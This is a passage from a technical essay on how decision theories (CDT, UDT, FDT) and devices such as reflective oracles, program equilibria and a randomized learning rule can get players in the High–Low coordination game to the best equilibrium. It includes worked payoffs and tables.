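| Payoff with independent draws | 5 | 4.15 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 5 | 8.15 | 10 |
| Payoff with matching draws | 5 | 5.50 | 6.67 | 7.50 | 8.33 | 9.50 | 10 |

UDT evaluates whole policies in advance, so it compares every point on the curve and selects q = 1, the higher peak. A pair that could only make small improvements would stay at q = 0 if it started there. With independent draws, the pair would do no better than at the start until q passed 2/3.

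### Not knowing which copy you are

CDT can also lead to the same policy in another way. Suppose a single agent plays High–Low for both players, first as Ann and then as Bob, but can't remember the first turn or tell which turn it is. Taylor's 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* describes a general class of such problems. The agent passes through a series of states. In each state, it makes an observation and takes an action, which leads to the next state, possibly with some randomness. The final state determines the payoff. The agent forgets everything earlier, so its policy can depend only on the current observation.

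A CDT agent in such a problem needs probabilities for where it is. Taylor uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which the probability of being in a state is proportional to the number of times the agent expects to pass through it. An agent that plays High with probability q passes through the first turn once. On average, it reaches the second turn q times after playing High and 1 − q times after playing Low. These counts add up to 2, so the probabilities are 1/2, q/2 and (1 − q)/2.

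CDT then evaluates one act on the present turn and assumes that the other turn follows the policy:

High: 1/2 × 10q + q/2 × 10 + (1 − q)/2 × 0 = 10q

Low: 1/2 × 5(1 − q) + q/2 × 0 + (1 − q)/2 × 5 = 5(1 − q)

These are the formulas for a player facing an independent partner, with q in place of p. A policy passes the test if every act it uses is best by these formulas, given that the agent expects to follow the policy. The policies that pass are therefore the three Nash equilibria of High–Low, at q = 0, q = 1/3 and q = 1.

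Taylor proves that UDT's policy always passes by considering a tiny change in the policy. Such a change hardly ever alters more than one act, so its effect on the payoff is almost exactly the sum of the effects of altering one act at a time, each weighted by how often the agent is in the relevant state. SIA uses the same weights. So if CDT ranks an act above one the policy uses, the agent can raise its expected payoff by shifting a little probability towards the better act, which means the policy was not the best one available. In High–Low, for example, the slope of the payoff curve at q is 30q − 10, which is twice the difference between 10q and 5(1 − q) because the agent has two turns.

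The converse fails, since q = 0 passes too. An agent that expects to play Low on its other turn has good reason to play Low on this one. For example, suppose a forgetful driver will pass two junctions that look alike. Turning off at the first is worth 1 to her, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving straight on at both is worth 2. Her best policy is to drive on both times. But if her policy is always to turn off, she knows she is at the first junction, and that driving on would only take her to the second, where she would turn off and get nothing. So under CDT with SIA, she should turn off. She can therefore get stuck at the worse outcome even though she has no partner whose motives or reasoning she could doubt.

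UDT lets an agent coordinate with itself in a way that CDT does not. A UDT agent can compare "always turn off" with "always drive on", while a CDT agent, even with these probabilities, compares only acts on one occasion and takes its behaviour elsewhere as given. The same difference appears when one copy sees the numeral 1 and the other sees 2, so that a policy must specify an action for each numeral. If the current policy is Low for both, changing the action for either numeral alone lowers the payoff from 5 to 0. A UDT agent considers all four combinations of actions and finds that High for both gives a payoff of 10.

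### Partners who are not exact copies

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the result about exact copies to a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. They also show that a policy passes the test exactly when the payoff's initial rate of change is zero or negative as the agent shifts the policy towards any one act. The policy q = 1/3 passes, even though it is the lowest point on the curve, because the curve is flat there.

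Their main contribution is to extend the argument to partners who resemble the agent imperfectly. They describe such a partner by a dependence function, which gives the partner's policy for each policy the agent might have. Suppose Bob follows Ann's policy 80 per cent of the time and tosses a fair coin otherwise. If she plays High with probability q, he plays it with probability 0.8q + 0.1, and her expected payoff is

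10q(0.8q + 0.1) + 5(1 − q)(0.9 − 0.8q) = 12q² − 7.5q + 4.5.

The best policy is still High, which is now worth 9. To derive it from CDT, Cooper and colleagues let Ann consider that she may be the reasoning that produces Bob's choice. Because Bob uses her policy only 80 per cent of the time, this possibility gets a weight of 0.8, against 1 for being Ann herself, so the probabilities are 4/9 and 5/9. CDT then permits always playing High, but it also permits always playing Low, which is worth 4.5, and playing High with probability 0.3125, the lowest point on the new curve.

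The method works for any dependence function without jumps or sharp corners, but it has the same weakness for all of them. In one of the paper's own examples, a bank robber plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin. The robber must decide twice, forgets her first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The twin's probability of cooperating is a nonlinear function of the robber's. The robber's best policy is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time. That policy passes the test, but so do always defecting and the worst policy available to her, which is to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time.

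For dependence functions that jump, Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable set of beliefs about where one is can always make the best policy acceptable under CDT. They call a set of beliefs reasonable if it gives no weight to situations that cannot arise, gives some weight to being an exact copy that may exist, and implies that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to choose it.

A causal theorist can therefore accept High against a copy or near-copy, if she is willing to treat which of the two players she is as uncertain. She still has no reason to prefer High to Low, because this uncertainty leaves her with several policies that each make sense if she expects to follow them.

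### Hilltops and equilibria

Emmons and colleagues prove a similar result for common-payoff games with any number of players. They consider interchangeable players who all use the same policy, and call that policy locally optimal if no small change that they all make together would raise the payoff. They prove that every locally optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player could raise the payoff by changing policy alone, however large the change. This is surprising because local optimality is a condition only on small joint changes.

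To see why, suppose that one player could gain by switching to some act while the others keep to the policy. Now suppose that all the players shift a small probability ε towards that act. The chance that this changes exactly one player's behaviour is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that it changes the behaviour of two or more shrinks at least as fast as ε². By assumption, a change by one player alone raises the payoff on average. If ε is small enough, this gain outweighs any loss from several players changing at once. The joint shift therefore raises the payoff, so the policy was not locally optimal.

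In High–Low, q = 0 and q = 1 are both local peaks, so the theorem guarantees that neither player will want to leave Low, just as it guarantees that neither will want to leave High. Emmons and colleagues point out that when learning agents share a policy, changing one agent alone cannot improve on a local peak; at least two have to change. They also show that an equilibrium need not be a peak, using the example of two self-driving taxis that are useful only if they go to the same one of two equally good places. If each taxi tosses a coin, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, yet this is the worst policy they could share, as q = 1/3 is in High–Low.

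A pair that can only climb reaches High if q starts above 1/3, which happens two-thirds of the time when the starting value is random. If the pair climbs from ten random starting points and keeps the best result, it misses High only if all ten are below 1/3, which has a probability of about 1 in 59,000.

Emmons and colleagues tested this method on randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five options each. A single run found the best known policy up to 93 per cent of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24 per cent of the time in some harder games. The best of ten runs found it at least 87 per cent of the time. Players can follow UDT's instruction to pick the best policy only if someone has already found that policy, and in large games nobody can be sure of having found it.

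### Schwarz's duplicates

In High–Low, copies do well because the best outcome is one in which they act alike. Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, describes a game in which the best outcomes require them to act differently:

| | Column: First | Column: Second |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: First** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row: Second** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row and Column are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, in a deterministic universe, and they know it. They are certain to make the same choice, so they will get either 0 or 1. Schwarz thinks that Second must be the better choice, and says that he finds this more obvious than taking one box in Newcomb's problem. (He later found the puzzle in papers that Reed Richter wrote in the mid-1980s.)

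EDT and FDT both recommend Second, because it leads to a payoff of 1 and First leads to 0. Schwarz would like to reach the same answer with CDT but can't see how. Suppose both duplicates choose Second. To work out what would have happened if Row had chosen First, we look at the most similar world in which he does, where a small miracle occurs in his brain. There is no reason for a matching miracle in Column's brain, so Column would still have chosen Second and they would both have got 2. CDT therefore recommends that Row switch to First. But if he does choose First, so does Column, and CDT then recommends switching back.

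In High–Low, CDT recommended whichever action Ann expected to take, but here it recommends whichever option Row does not expect to take. The only stable state is a probability of 1/3 for First. If the other player chooses First with that probability, both options are worth 4/3 to Row: 2 × 2/3 for First and 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 for Second.

Whether that is good advice depends on where the randomness comes from. Let r be the probability of First in the duplicates' shared policy. With independent draws, the policy is worth

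2 × 2r(1 − r) + (1 − r)² = 1 + 2r − 3r².

This is highest at r = 1/3, where it equals 4/3, more than they get by always choosing Second. A UDT player would choose this policy. By the theorem about symmetric teams, it is an equilibrium, and it is also acceptable under CDT.

But Schwarz's duplicates can't make independent draws. As a commenter on his post pointed out, if both toss a coin, the tosses land the same way. Their shared policy is therefore worth only 1 − r, which is highest at r = 0, so UDT now recommends Second, as EDT and FDT do. A duplicate who followed CDT's one stable policy would expect 4/3 but get an average of 2/3. Cooper and colleagues assume that players randomise independently once their policies are fixed, and they prove that their results need this assumption. In Schwarz's case, where the assumption fails, always choosing Second is the best policy, but it isn't stable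 under CDT, which holds the other duplicate's choice fixed.

Neither policy gets them the 2 they could get by choosing different options from each other. To do that, they need something that distinguishes them. If one sees the word "Row" and the other sees "Column", the policy "First if Row, Second if Column" is worth 2. The reverse policy is also worth 2, but duplicates who share a procedure will both choose the same one of these two policies. Small differences between otherwise identical players are harmless or a nuisance in High–Low, but here the players need them to reach the best outcome.

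### When the players have different options

So far Ann and Bob have had the same two options, and it has been clear what it means for them to do the same thing. Now suppose that Ann is cooking dinner and Bob is bringing the drinks. They can't communicate. She can make fish or stew, and he can bring white wine, red wine or beer. The numbers are the payoff that each of them gets:

| | Bob: White | Bob: Red | Bob: Beer |
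|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Fish** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann: Stew** | 0 | 5 | 4 |

This game has the same problem as High–Low. Fish with white wine is the best outcome, but stew with red wine is also an equilibrium, and if Ann expects red wine she should make stew. Superrationality doesn't help her, because she and Bob can't make the same choice. UDT doesn't help either, because there is no single q to adjust.

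Under FDT, Ann considers what would happen if her decision function's output were "fish". She can't infer anything about Bob from this until she knows how his decision depends on the same function. Suppose they both follow the procedure "choose the first option in alphabetical order". Ann makes fish, Bob brings beer, and they get nothing, although they decided in the same way. If they both follow the procedure "do your part in the best combination", they get 10. But that procedure is team reasoning, so assuming that Bob follows it means assuming that he is a team reasoner. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that FDT faces new conceptual problems of its own, and deciding which descriptions of a procedure count is surely one of them.

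Bob's options can't be paired one-to-one with Ann's, because he can bring beer as well as white or red wine. If he could bring only white or red wine, matching up their options would be enough. Emmons and colleagues require interchangeable players to have the same set of actions, though they conjecture that their theorem also holds when the actions merely have different names. Cooper and colleagues likewise allow for a copy who faces an equivalent decision with different labels.

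A dependence function can link the probabilities of Ann's and Bob's choices without pairing the choices themselves, and the advice then depends on the function's form. Suppose Ann makes fish with probability q. If Bob brings white wine with probability q and red otherwise, the expected payoff is the familiar 10q² + 5(1 − q)², and she should make fish. If he brings red wine with probability q and white otherwise, the expected payoff is 15q(1 − q), and the best she can do is toss a coin for an average of 3.75. The payoff table doesn't show which function is correct, so this approach needs an entire function as an input, where CDT needed only p.

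The argument does carry over if the two players share a procedure that covers both roles. Emmons and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules before they know what position they will occupy. Suppose both participants use one program that takes a role as input and outputs an action. There are six policies, one for each combination of dish and drink, and the best is "fish if cooking, white wine if bringing the drinks". The choice of policy is symmetric even though the participants have different roles at the dinner. Emmons and colleagues expect such cases to be common among artificial agents that share source code or learned parameters.

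Two strangers did not get their habits of thought from a common program. Ann may believe that Bob would fill in the table of roles as she does because any rational person would. But this is Hofstadter's premise again, and it assumes that there is only one rational answer.

Fourny extends superrationality to asymmetric games by assuming that each player would have anticipated the other's choice correctly, whatever it had been. This replaces the assumption that the players act alike. His method calculates the most that each player can guarantee herself, deletes every outcome that gives some player less than her guarantee, and repeats the calculation on the remaining outcomes. It requires that no two outcomes tie, so one has to replace the three zeros in the dinner example with slightly different small numbers, say 0.3 for stew with white wine, 0.2 for fish with beer and 0.1 for fish with red.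 Each player can then guarantee 0.3, which eliminates fish with red wine and fish with beer. White wine is the only drink left with fish, so Ann can guarantee herself 10 by making fish, which eliminates every other outcome. Fourny's method finds the best dinner without a shared procedure, but only for players who are certain to predict each other.

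## Different players who predict each other's policies

Fourny's method requires perfect prediction, which two computer programs can't achieve simply by running each other. If Ann's program runs Bob's to see what he will do, and his runs hers, each run starts another and neither program ever chooses. A faster way of predicting could still lead to a contradiction. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players run fixed programs and predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched sides.

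The proposed solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It lets Ann and Bob predict each other even if they reason differently and have different options.

### What a reflective oracle answers

Given a threshold and a program that outputs 1 or 0, the oracle must answer yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

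The oracle avoids contradictions by randomising. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be false. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would be false too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold the oracle may give either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

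A CDT player can use the oracle by turning her decision into a question of this kind. Ann first scales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which in High–Low means dividing them by 10. She then writes a program that acts as a biased coin and lands heads with probability

(1 + value of High − value of Low) ÷ 2.

Ann's coin is more likely to land heads than tails exactly when High is worth more to her than Low. She asks the oracle whether the probability of heads is above one half, and plays High if the answer is yes and Low if it is no. If Bob plays High with probability p, High is worth p on the new scale and Low is worth 0.5(1 − p), so the coin lands heads with probability 0.25 + 0.75p. This is above one half when p is above 1/3, the same threshold as before. Ann doesn't need to know p, because her coin's program simulates the game, including Bob's program. Bob's program queries the oracle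 about his own coin, whose program contains Ann's.

The oracle's answers to Ann and Bob must be consistent with each other, and there are only three ways to achieve this:

| Probability that the oracle says yes to each player | Probability of heads for each coin | Answer that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | Either |
| 0 | 1/4 | No |

These are the three Nash equilibria of High–Low. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that CDT players who use a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads them to it. In the dinner game, for example, one oracle leads to fish with white wine and another to stew with red.

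Accurate prediction prevents the mismatches that common knowledge of rationality allowed, except those that occur by chance in the mixed equilibrium. But (Low, Low) remains possible, because if the oracle answers no to both players, each has predicted the other perfectly and chosen the best reply. The oracle provides the p that CDT needed as an input, but the players' reasoning doesn't determine which oracle they have.

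### Programs that read each other

Ann and Bob might do better if each one's action could depend on how the other decides. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action for her. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the actions are programs.

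Tennenholtz's main example is a program that checks whether the other program is a copy of itself. A version for High–Low, called Match here, follows the rule "If the other program's text is identical to mine, play High; otherwise play Low." If Ann and Bob both submit Match, they get 10 each. No other program could get either of them more, so this is an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same idea makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because the program defects against any program that isn't a copy of it.

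The players are also in equilibrium if both submit Always Low, which plays Low without looking at the other program. If Ann replaces hers, the new program can get her 0 by playing High or 5 by playing Low, so she gains nothing.

Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing or randomising independently, as long as each gets at least her threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to. In High–Low, Bob can hold Ann to 10/3 by playing High with probability 1/3, since both her actions are then worth 10/3. A program equilibrium can therefore produce the 5 each player gets when both play Low, but also many other payoffs, including some below 5. Suppose both players submit the program "If the other program is identical to mine, toss a coin between High and Low; otherwise play High with probability 1/3." They average 3.75 each,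 which is less than they would get if both played Low, but they are in equilibrium because either would get only 10/3 by switching to another program.

The ordinary game had equilibria worth 10, 5 and 10/3. With programs, every payoff from 10/3 to 10 is possible in equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the additional equilibria include cooperation, which was not an equilibrium before. In High–Low, the best outcome was already an equilibrium, so all the additional payoffs are lower than the 10 that players could already get.

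### Is Always Low a bad program?

Always Low looks like a worse choice than Match. Match plays Low against anything but a copy of itself, so it also gets 5 against Always Low, and it gets 10 against another Match. If these were the only two programs, the payoffs would be the same as in Gauthier's game of seeking or ignoring the option that stands out. Match would weakly dominate Always Low, which means it would never do worse and would sometimes do better.

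But there are many other programs. One, called Adapt, plays Low if the other program is Always Low and High otherwise. It is a sensible program for someone who hopes to reach High but will make an exception for a partner who always plays Low. Match plays Low against Adapt, which plays High, so they both get 0. Always Low gets 5 against Adapt because both play Low.

No program weakly dominates Always Low, because every alternative does worse against a program called Enforce. Enforce plays Low if the other program's text is exactly Always Low, and otherwise plays High with probability 1/3. Always Low gets 5 against Enforce, while every other program gets 10/3, whatever it plays. Adapt alone does not rule out a dominating program, since a cleverer program could recognise Adapt and play High.

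| Payoff to Ann | Bob: Always Low | Bob: Match | Bob: Adapt | Bob: Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Always Low** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Ann: Match** | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10/3 |
| **Ann: Adapt** | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |

Ann may reasonably doubt that anyone would submit Enforce. It is itself weakly dominated, because a version that also played Low against Match would get 5 there instead of 10/3 and do just as well against everything else. But she can't dismiss Adapt so easily. If Bob might submit Always Low, Match or Adapt, Match is a better choice for her than Always Low only if she thinks Bob is more likely to submit Match than Adapt. So she again has to estimate probabilities, now for programs instead of actions. And in the new game, unlike the old one, Ann and Bob can both want to reach High, submit different programs for getting there, and end up with nothing.

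Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, make a similar criticism of programs like Match, which cooperate only if both players submit the same text. Even an extra comment in one copy would make two Match programs play Low against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also call equilibria between such programs brittle. They study programs that run the other program instead of comparing texts, so two programs that act alike get the same response.

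### Programs that copy each other's choices

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple program of this kind that Oesterheld designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2019. Adapted to High–Low, it plays High with 1 per cent probability, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its choice. When two of these programs play each other, each may run the other, which may in turn run the first again. But every run has a 1 per cent chance of stopping with High, so the chain is certain to end, after 100 runs on average. The earlier programs in the chain then copy that choice, and both players get 10.

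If Bob submits the copying program, Ann gets 10 from any program that always plays High and only 4.95 from Always Low. Bob's action now depends on hers, so she has a good individual reason to choose High. She no longer has to submit the same text as he does.

Always Low is still an equilibrium, because against it the copying program gets 4.95 and Always Low gets 5. But trying for High now risks very little. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will submit either Always Low or the copying program. By submitting the copying program instead of Always Low, she loses 0.05 if he submits Always Low and gains 5.05 if he submits the copying program. She should submit it if she thinks there is at least about a 1 per cent chance that he will too. In the ordinary game, she needed to be at least one-third confident that he would play High.

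This is a substantial improvement, and it is possible even if Ann doesn't care about the group and Bob doesn't resemble her. But they must be able to read and run each other's programs, and at least one of them must submit a program that responds to the other. If Bob's copying program stops with Low where Ann's stops with High, each plays High about half the time, and they average about 3.75. This is not an equilibrium, because Bob would do better to submit a program that always plays High, but they could still end up there if they chose their programs without consulting each other.

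Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program games don't settle how an agent should reason, because they assume that the people who choose the programs are rational. Ann must still predict Bob's choice to make her own, as in the original game. The paper describes equilibrium selection, the problem of choosing among several equilibria, as important and understudied for all the methods of cooperation it surveys. It also reports experiments in which standard learning algorithms ended up defecting against each other in program games, even though cooperative equilibria existed.

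### UDT among strangers

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a player can use UDT "unilaterally", without assuming that the others use it too. If all players have the same payoffs, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to use UDT, and this gives them all the highest payoff they could expect.

The premise is close to Marschak and Radner's result that a profile with the highest shared payoff is always an equilibrium, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An equilibrium gives Ann a reason to do her part if the others do theirs, but if Bob plays Low, she gets 0 by playing High. The post could mean that players should follow the best equilibrium whatever they expect of each other. That would repeat Harsanyi and Selten's axiom and assume the collective standard instead of deriving it.

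UDT doesn't require Ann to follow that rule, because which policy looks best in advance depends on her prior, the beliefs she starts with. Suppose her prior gives an 80 per cent chance that a stranger's policy is to play Low. High is then worth 2 to her and Low 4, so she adopts Low. If Bob's prior gives an 80 per cent chance that a stranger's policy is to play High, High is worth 8 to him and Low 1, so he adopts High. Both have followed UDT correctly, but they get nothing. If both had started with Ann's prior, they would have got 5.

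*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* traces this kind of failure to how UDT coordinates. An agent can coordinate with copies of itself by reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance, because they all have the same prior. Different agents may not share a prior, so an agent reasoning from behind her own veil can't tell what beliefs the others started with behind theirs. In practice, people often have similar beliefs because they have long been learning about the same world, but under UDT they must choose their policies as if they had not yet learned anything. The post suggests that players need to learn in order to settle on an equilibrium, but it offers this argument as an intuition, not a proof.

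### Choosing a better oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes using a cooperative one, whose results are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. In High–Low, the three consistent sets of answers are worth 10, 5 and 10/3 to each player, so a cooperative oracle gives the answers that lead to High.

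The definition has to specify whose interests count, because for every possible program with a goal, there is another with the opposite goal. If all of them counted, any improvement for Ann and Bob would make some other program worse off, so every result would be Pareto-optimal. Garrabrant therefore counts only the programs involved in the computation. Someone who wanted Ann and Bob to fail would not affect the oracle's answers about their game unless their programs referred to her.

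A cooperative oracle must still answer truthfully, and the players still follow their own programs. If Bob's program always plays Low, the oracle reports this and Ann plays Low too. Pareto optimality affects only the choice between sets of answers that are already consistent. Two CDT players need that choice made for them, but making it this way builds the collective standard into the oracle. Ann and Bob reason as before, and they reach High because whoever specified the oracle chose the one with the best results for them.

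*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that gives this task to the players. It divides their possible strategies into small regions, and over several rounds the players rule regions out, each starting with the one she likes least, until only one is left. Each player must rank one region above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, which prevents the players from ending up in the worse of two such regions. A commenter on the post doubts that a more general decision theory would produce this ranking rule.

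That doubt matters less in High–Low, where whatever is better for Ann is better for Bob, so each can rank the regions by their own payoff. The difficulty is ruling out (Low, Low), which requires at least one player to adopt a strategy that doesn't respond to Low with Low, even though Low is the best reply. If the procedure succeeds, the players end up at High and that player never has to carry out this response. But her willingness to do so comes from the procedure's rules, not from CDT.

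### Messages and handshakes

Anderlini (1999), in *Communication, Computability, and Common Interest Games*, considers one-shot games for two players in which a single outcome is best for both. The players have one round of free, unlimited communication before they choose. They can use only strategies that a computer could carry out, and an equilibrium must survive small, computable disturbances to those strategies. Only equilibria with the best payoffs pass this test, which in High–Low means 10 for each player.

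Bernheim's test with slips did not rule out Low, but messages can change this. Ann can send an unusual message, play High if Bob's message is encouraging, and play Low otherwise. If he never responds, she still gets 5 and has lost nothing by trying, so even a small chance that he would understand her could make the message worth sending.

Among the proposals that add something to the game, Anderlini's comes close to deriving High without assuming the collective standard, since none of his conditions requires the players to aim for the best joint outcome. But his theory depends on communication, which High–Low does not allow. His result also depends on which disturbances an equilibrium has to survive. A player who is certain that Bob will ignore every message and play Low still has good reason to play Low herself.

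The economist Arthur Robson proposed in 1990 that a "secret handshake" could move a population out of a poor equilibrium. Suppose everyone in a large population plays Low, and a few newcomers arrive with a signal that nobody else uses. The newcomers play High with anyone who returns the signal and Low with everyone else. They get 5 when they meet the original players and 10 when they meet each other. If newcomers are a share x of the population and people meet at random, their average payoff is 5 + 5x, while the original players get 5. If the more successful type becomes more common over time, the newcomers will eventually take over. Match would spread in the same way in a population of Always Low programs, with its own text as the signal.

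In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an impostor can give the signal and then defect against someone who cooperates. In High–Low, an impostor who gives the signal and plays Low gets nothing from a newcomer, so faking the signal gains nothing. But the newcomers still need a signal that the original players don't react to. Suppose the original players respond to it by playing High with probability 1/3. When a newcomer meets one of them, each gets only 10/3 on average. The newcomers then do better than the original players only if they already make up more than a fifth of the population, so a small group of them would die out.

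In the handshake argument, High spreads because players who use the signal get higher payoffs for themselves, so the argument does not assume that anyone wants what is best for the group. It explains how a population might come to play High over many encounters, but it does not help Ann choose in a single game unless she and Bob already know a signal and can exchange it.

### Acting as if the other player could see

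In strong Stackelberg reasoning, which Gold and Colman discuss, a player chooses as though she moves first and the other player sees her move and responds. The name comes from an economic model in which two firms move in this order. Ann therefore compares the 10 from both playing High with the 5 from both playing Low, and plays High. This reasoning requires neither a signal nor a special oracle.

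Bob can reason the same way, with himself as the first to move, so he also plays High. This works in any common-payoff game with one best profile, because each player picks the action that could lead to the highest shared payoff. In the dinner game, Ann makes fish and Bob brings white wine. But it can fail when the players want different things. Suppose meeting at the opera is worth 10 to Ann and 5 to Bob, meeting at the cinema is worth 5 to her and 10 to him, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. Each acts as though the other will follow, so Ann goes to the opera, Bob goes to the cinema, and neither gets anything.

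*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a similar problem for UDT agents, which want the option of moving first in every game. If two such agents meet, each tries to settle its policy before the other does, so each has an incentive to decide quickly, with little information. In High–Low, both could act as Stackelberg leaders without harm, because both would commit to High.

Stackelberg reasoning derives High from Ann's own payoff, without assuming the collective standard. It does assume that Bob will respond to her choice, which CDT doesn't allow when the players choose at the same time. If she knows that he uses Stackelberg reasoning too, she can predict that he will play High, and CDT also recommends High. But this requires her to know how he reasons as well, because if he plays Low out of habit, she gets nothing by playing High.

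In a program game, the assumption that Bob will respond can be true. If his program runs Ann's and plays the best reply, she can submit a program that always plays High and be certain of getting 10. But if both submit programs that only respond, the two programs run each other forever. This is why the copying program has to play High 1 per cent of the time without running the other program.

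## Reaching High through repeated play

Players who can't read each other's programs may still respond to each other if they play High–Low repeatedly and see the earlier results. Repetition alone does not get them to High. Suppose that in each round one randomly chosen player makes the best reply to the other's last action, and the other repeats that action. If Ann and Bob start at (Low, Low), whoever is chosen keeps playing Low because it is the best reply to Low. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, proves more generally that players in a large population never leave a strict Nash equilibrium if they revise one at a time and always choose the current best reply. In a strict Nash equilibrium, each player's action is the only best reply to what the others are doing.

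If they start with different actions, the result depends on who is picked to revise first. When Ann starts at High and Bob at Low, they reach High if Bob revises first and Low if Ann does. If both revised in every round, they would keep swapping actions and never match.

### Switching more readily after a bad result

The 2018 post that gave High–Low its payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 proposes a rule that does escape from Low. It applies to any common-payoff game with n players who each have the same k actions. The players go through a number of practice rounds, of which the last is the real game:

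1. In the first round, every player picks an action at random.
2. In each later round, a shared random number picks out one player, with equal chances for all. The others repeat their last actions.
3. The player who was picked looks at the payoff u from the previous round. With probability e^(−α(u − m)) she draws a new action at random from all k, which may turn out to be the one she already had. Otherwise she repeats her last action too.

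Here m is a number that no payoff falls below, and α is a positive number. The larger α is, the less likely a player is to redraw after a good payoff. In High–Low, m is 0. At α = 1, a player who just got 0 always redraws, one who got 5 redraws about 0.7 per cent of the time, and one who got 10 redraws about once in 22,000 rounds.

The post suggests that the practice rounds may be either real games that the players have already played or a series of separate games between agents with more and more computing power, each able to simulate the earlier ones. On the second reading, the rounds resemble the stages of deliberation in Skyrms's model, except that Skyrms's players always move towards the better action and so can't get out of Low.

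### Why the best profile wins in the long run

The post proves that for any ε > 0, there is an α for which the players' expected payoff comes within ε of the game's highest payoff as the number of rounds grows.

The proof treats play as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current state. The state here is the profile that the players have just played. Take two profiles, a and b, that differ in one player's action. To get from a to b, the random number has to pick that player (probability 1/n), she has to redraw, and she has to draw the right action (probability 1/k). Now suppose that the players are at each profile with a probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is its payoff. The frequency of steps from a to b is then proportional to

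e^(αU(a)) × e^(−α(U(a) − m)) ÷ nk = e^(αm) ÷ nk.

U(a) cancels, so steps from b to a are exactly as frequent as steps from a to b. This property, called detailed balance, holds for every pair of profiles, so the probabilities don't change. Enough redraws can take the players from any profile to any other, and a redraw can also leave the profile unchanged. By a standard theorem, only one set of probabilities is then stable, and play approaches it from any starting point.

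It remains to choose α. If g is the gap between the highest payoff and the second highest, a best profile is at least e^(αg) times as likely as any inferior one. There are fewer than kⁿ inferior profiles, so a large enough α makes their combined probability as small as one likes. The post shows that this value is enough:

α = [n ln k + ln(highest payoff − m) − ln ε] ÷ g

For High–Low and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives an α of about 1.2.

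### The price of a high α

The post doesn't work through its own example. The figures below are calculated from its formulas:

| α | Long-run share of (High, High) | Long-run mean payoff | Average rounds from (Low, Low) to (High, High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 9.50 | 53 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 9.97 | 598 |
| 2 | 99.995% | 9.9998 | about 88,000 |

The shares come from the weights e^(10α) for (High, High), e^(5α) for (Low, Low) and 1 for each mismatch. At α = 1, the first two weights are about 22,026 and 148.

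The last column follows from how a pair leaves (Low, Low). The player who was picked redraws with probability e^(−5α), and half of all redraws come out High, so the pair waits 2e^(5α) rounds on average before one player switches. The pair then stays mismatched for two rounds on average and is equally likely to end up on High or Low. It therefore needs two attempts on average to reach (High, High), which take 4e^(5α) + 4 rounds in all.

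The players spend most of their time at (High, High) only because they leave it much more slowly than they leave (Low, Low). A mismatch is equally likely to end in either state. Moving from (High, High) back to (Low, Low) takes 4e^(10α) + 4 rounds, or about 88,000 at α = 1.

A commenter on the post objected that the high α required by the theorem means very little exploration, so players may take a long time to find the best outcome. The table supports this objection. At α = 2, half of all pairs reach Low before High, and a pair at Low stays there for about 44,000 rounds on average before either player tries another action. The post's author replied that the aim was to solve a theoretical problem, not to produce a usable algorithm. Related search methods are faster and are used in practice, but they would require each player to work out what she would have got from an action she did not take.

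More players make matters much worse. Suppose 20 people play a version of High–Low that pays 10 if all choose High, 5 if all choose Low, and nothing otherwise. There are now more than a million worthless profiles, each with a weight of 1, and at α = 1 they swamp the best one, which gets only about 2 per cent of the rounds. Raising α to 2 brings its share to 99.8 per cent, but from all Low the group then needs about 2.3 million rounds on average to get there. (These figures too are calculated from the post's rule.)

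### Is the rule individually rational?

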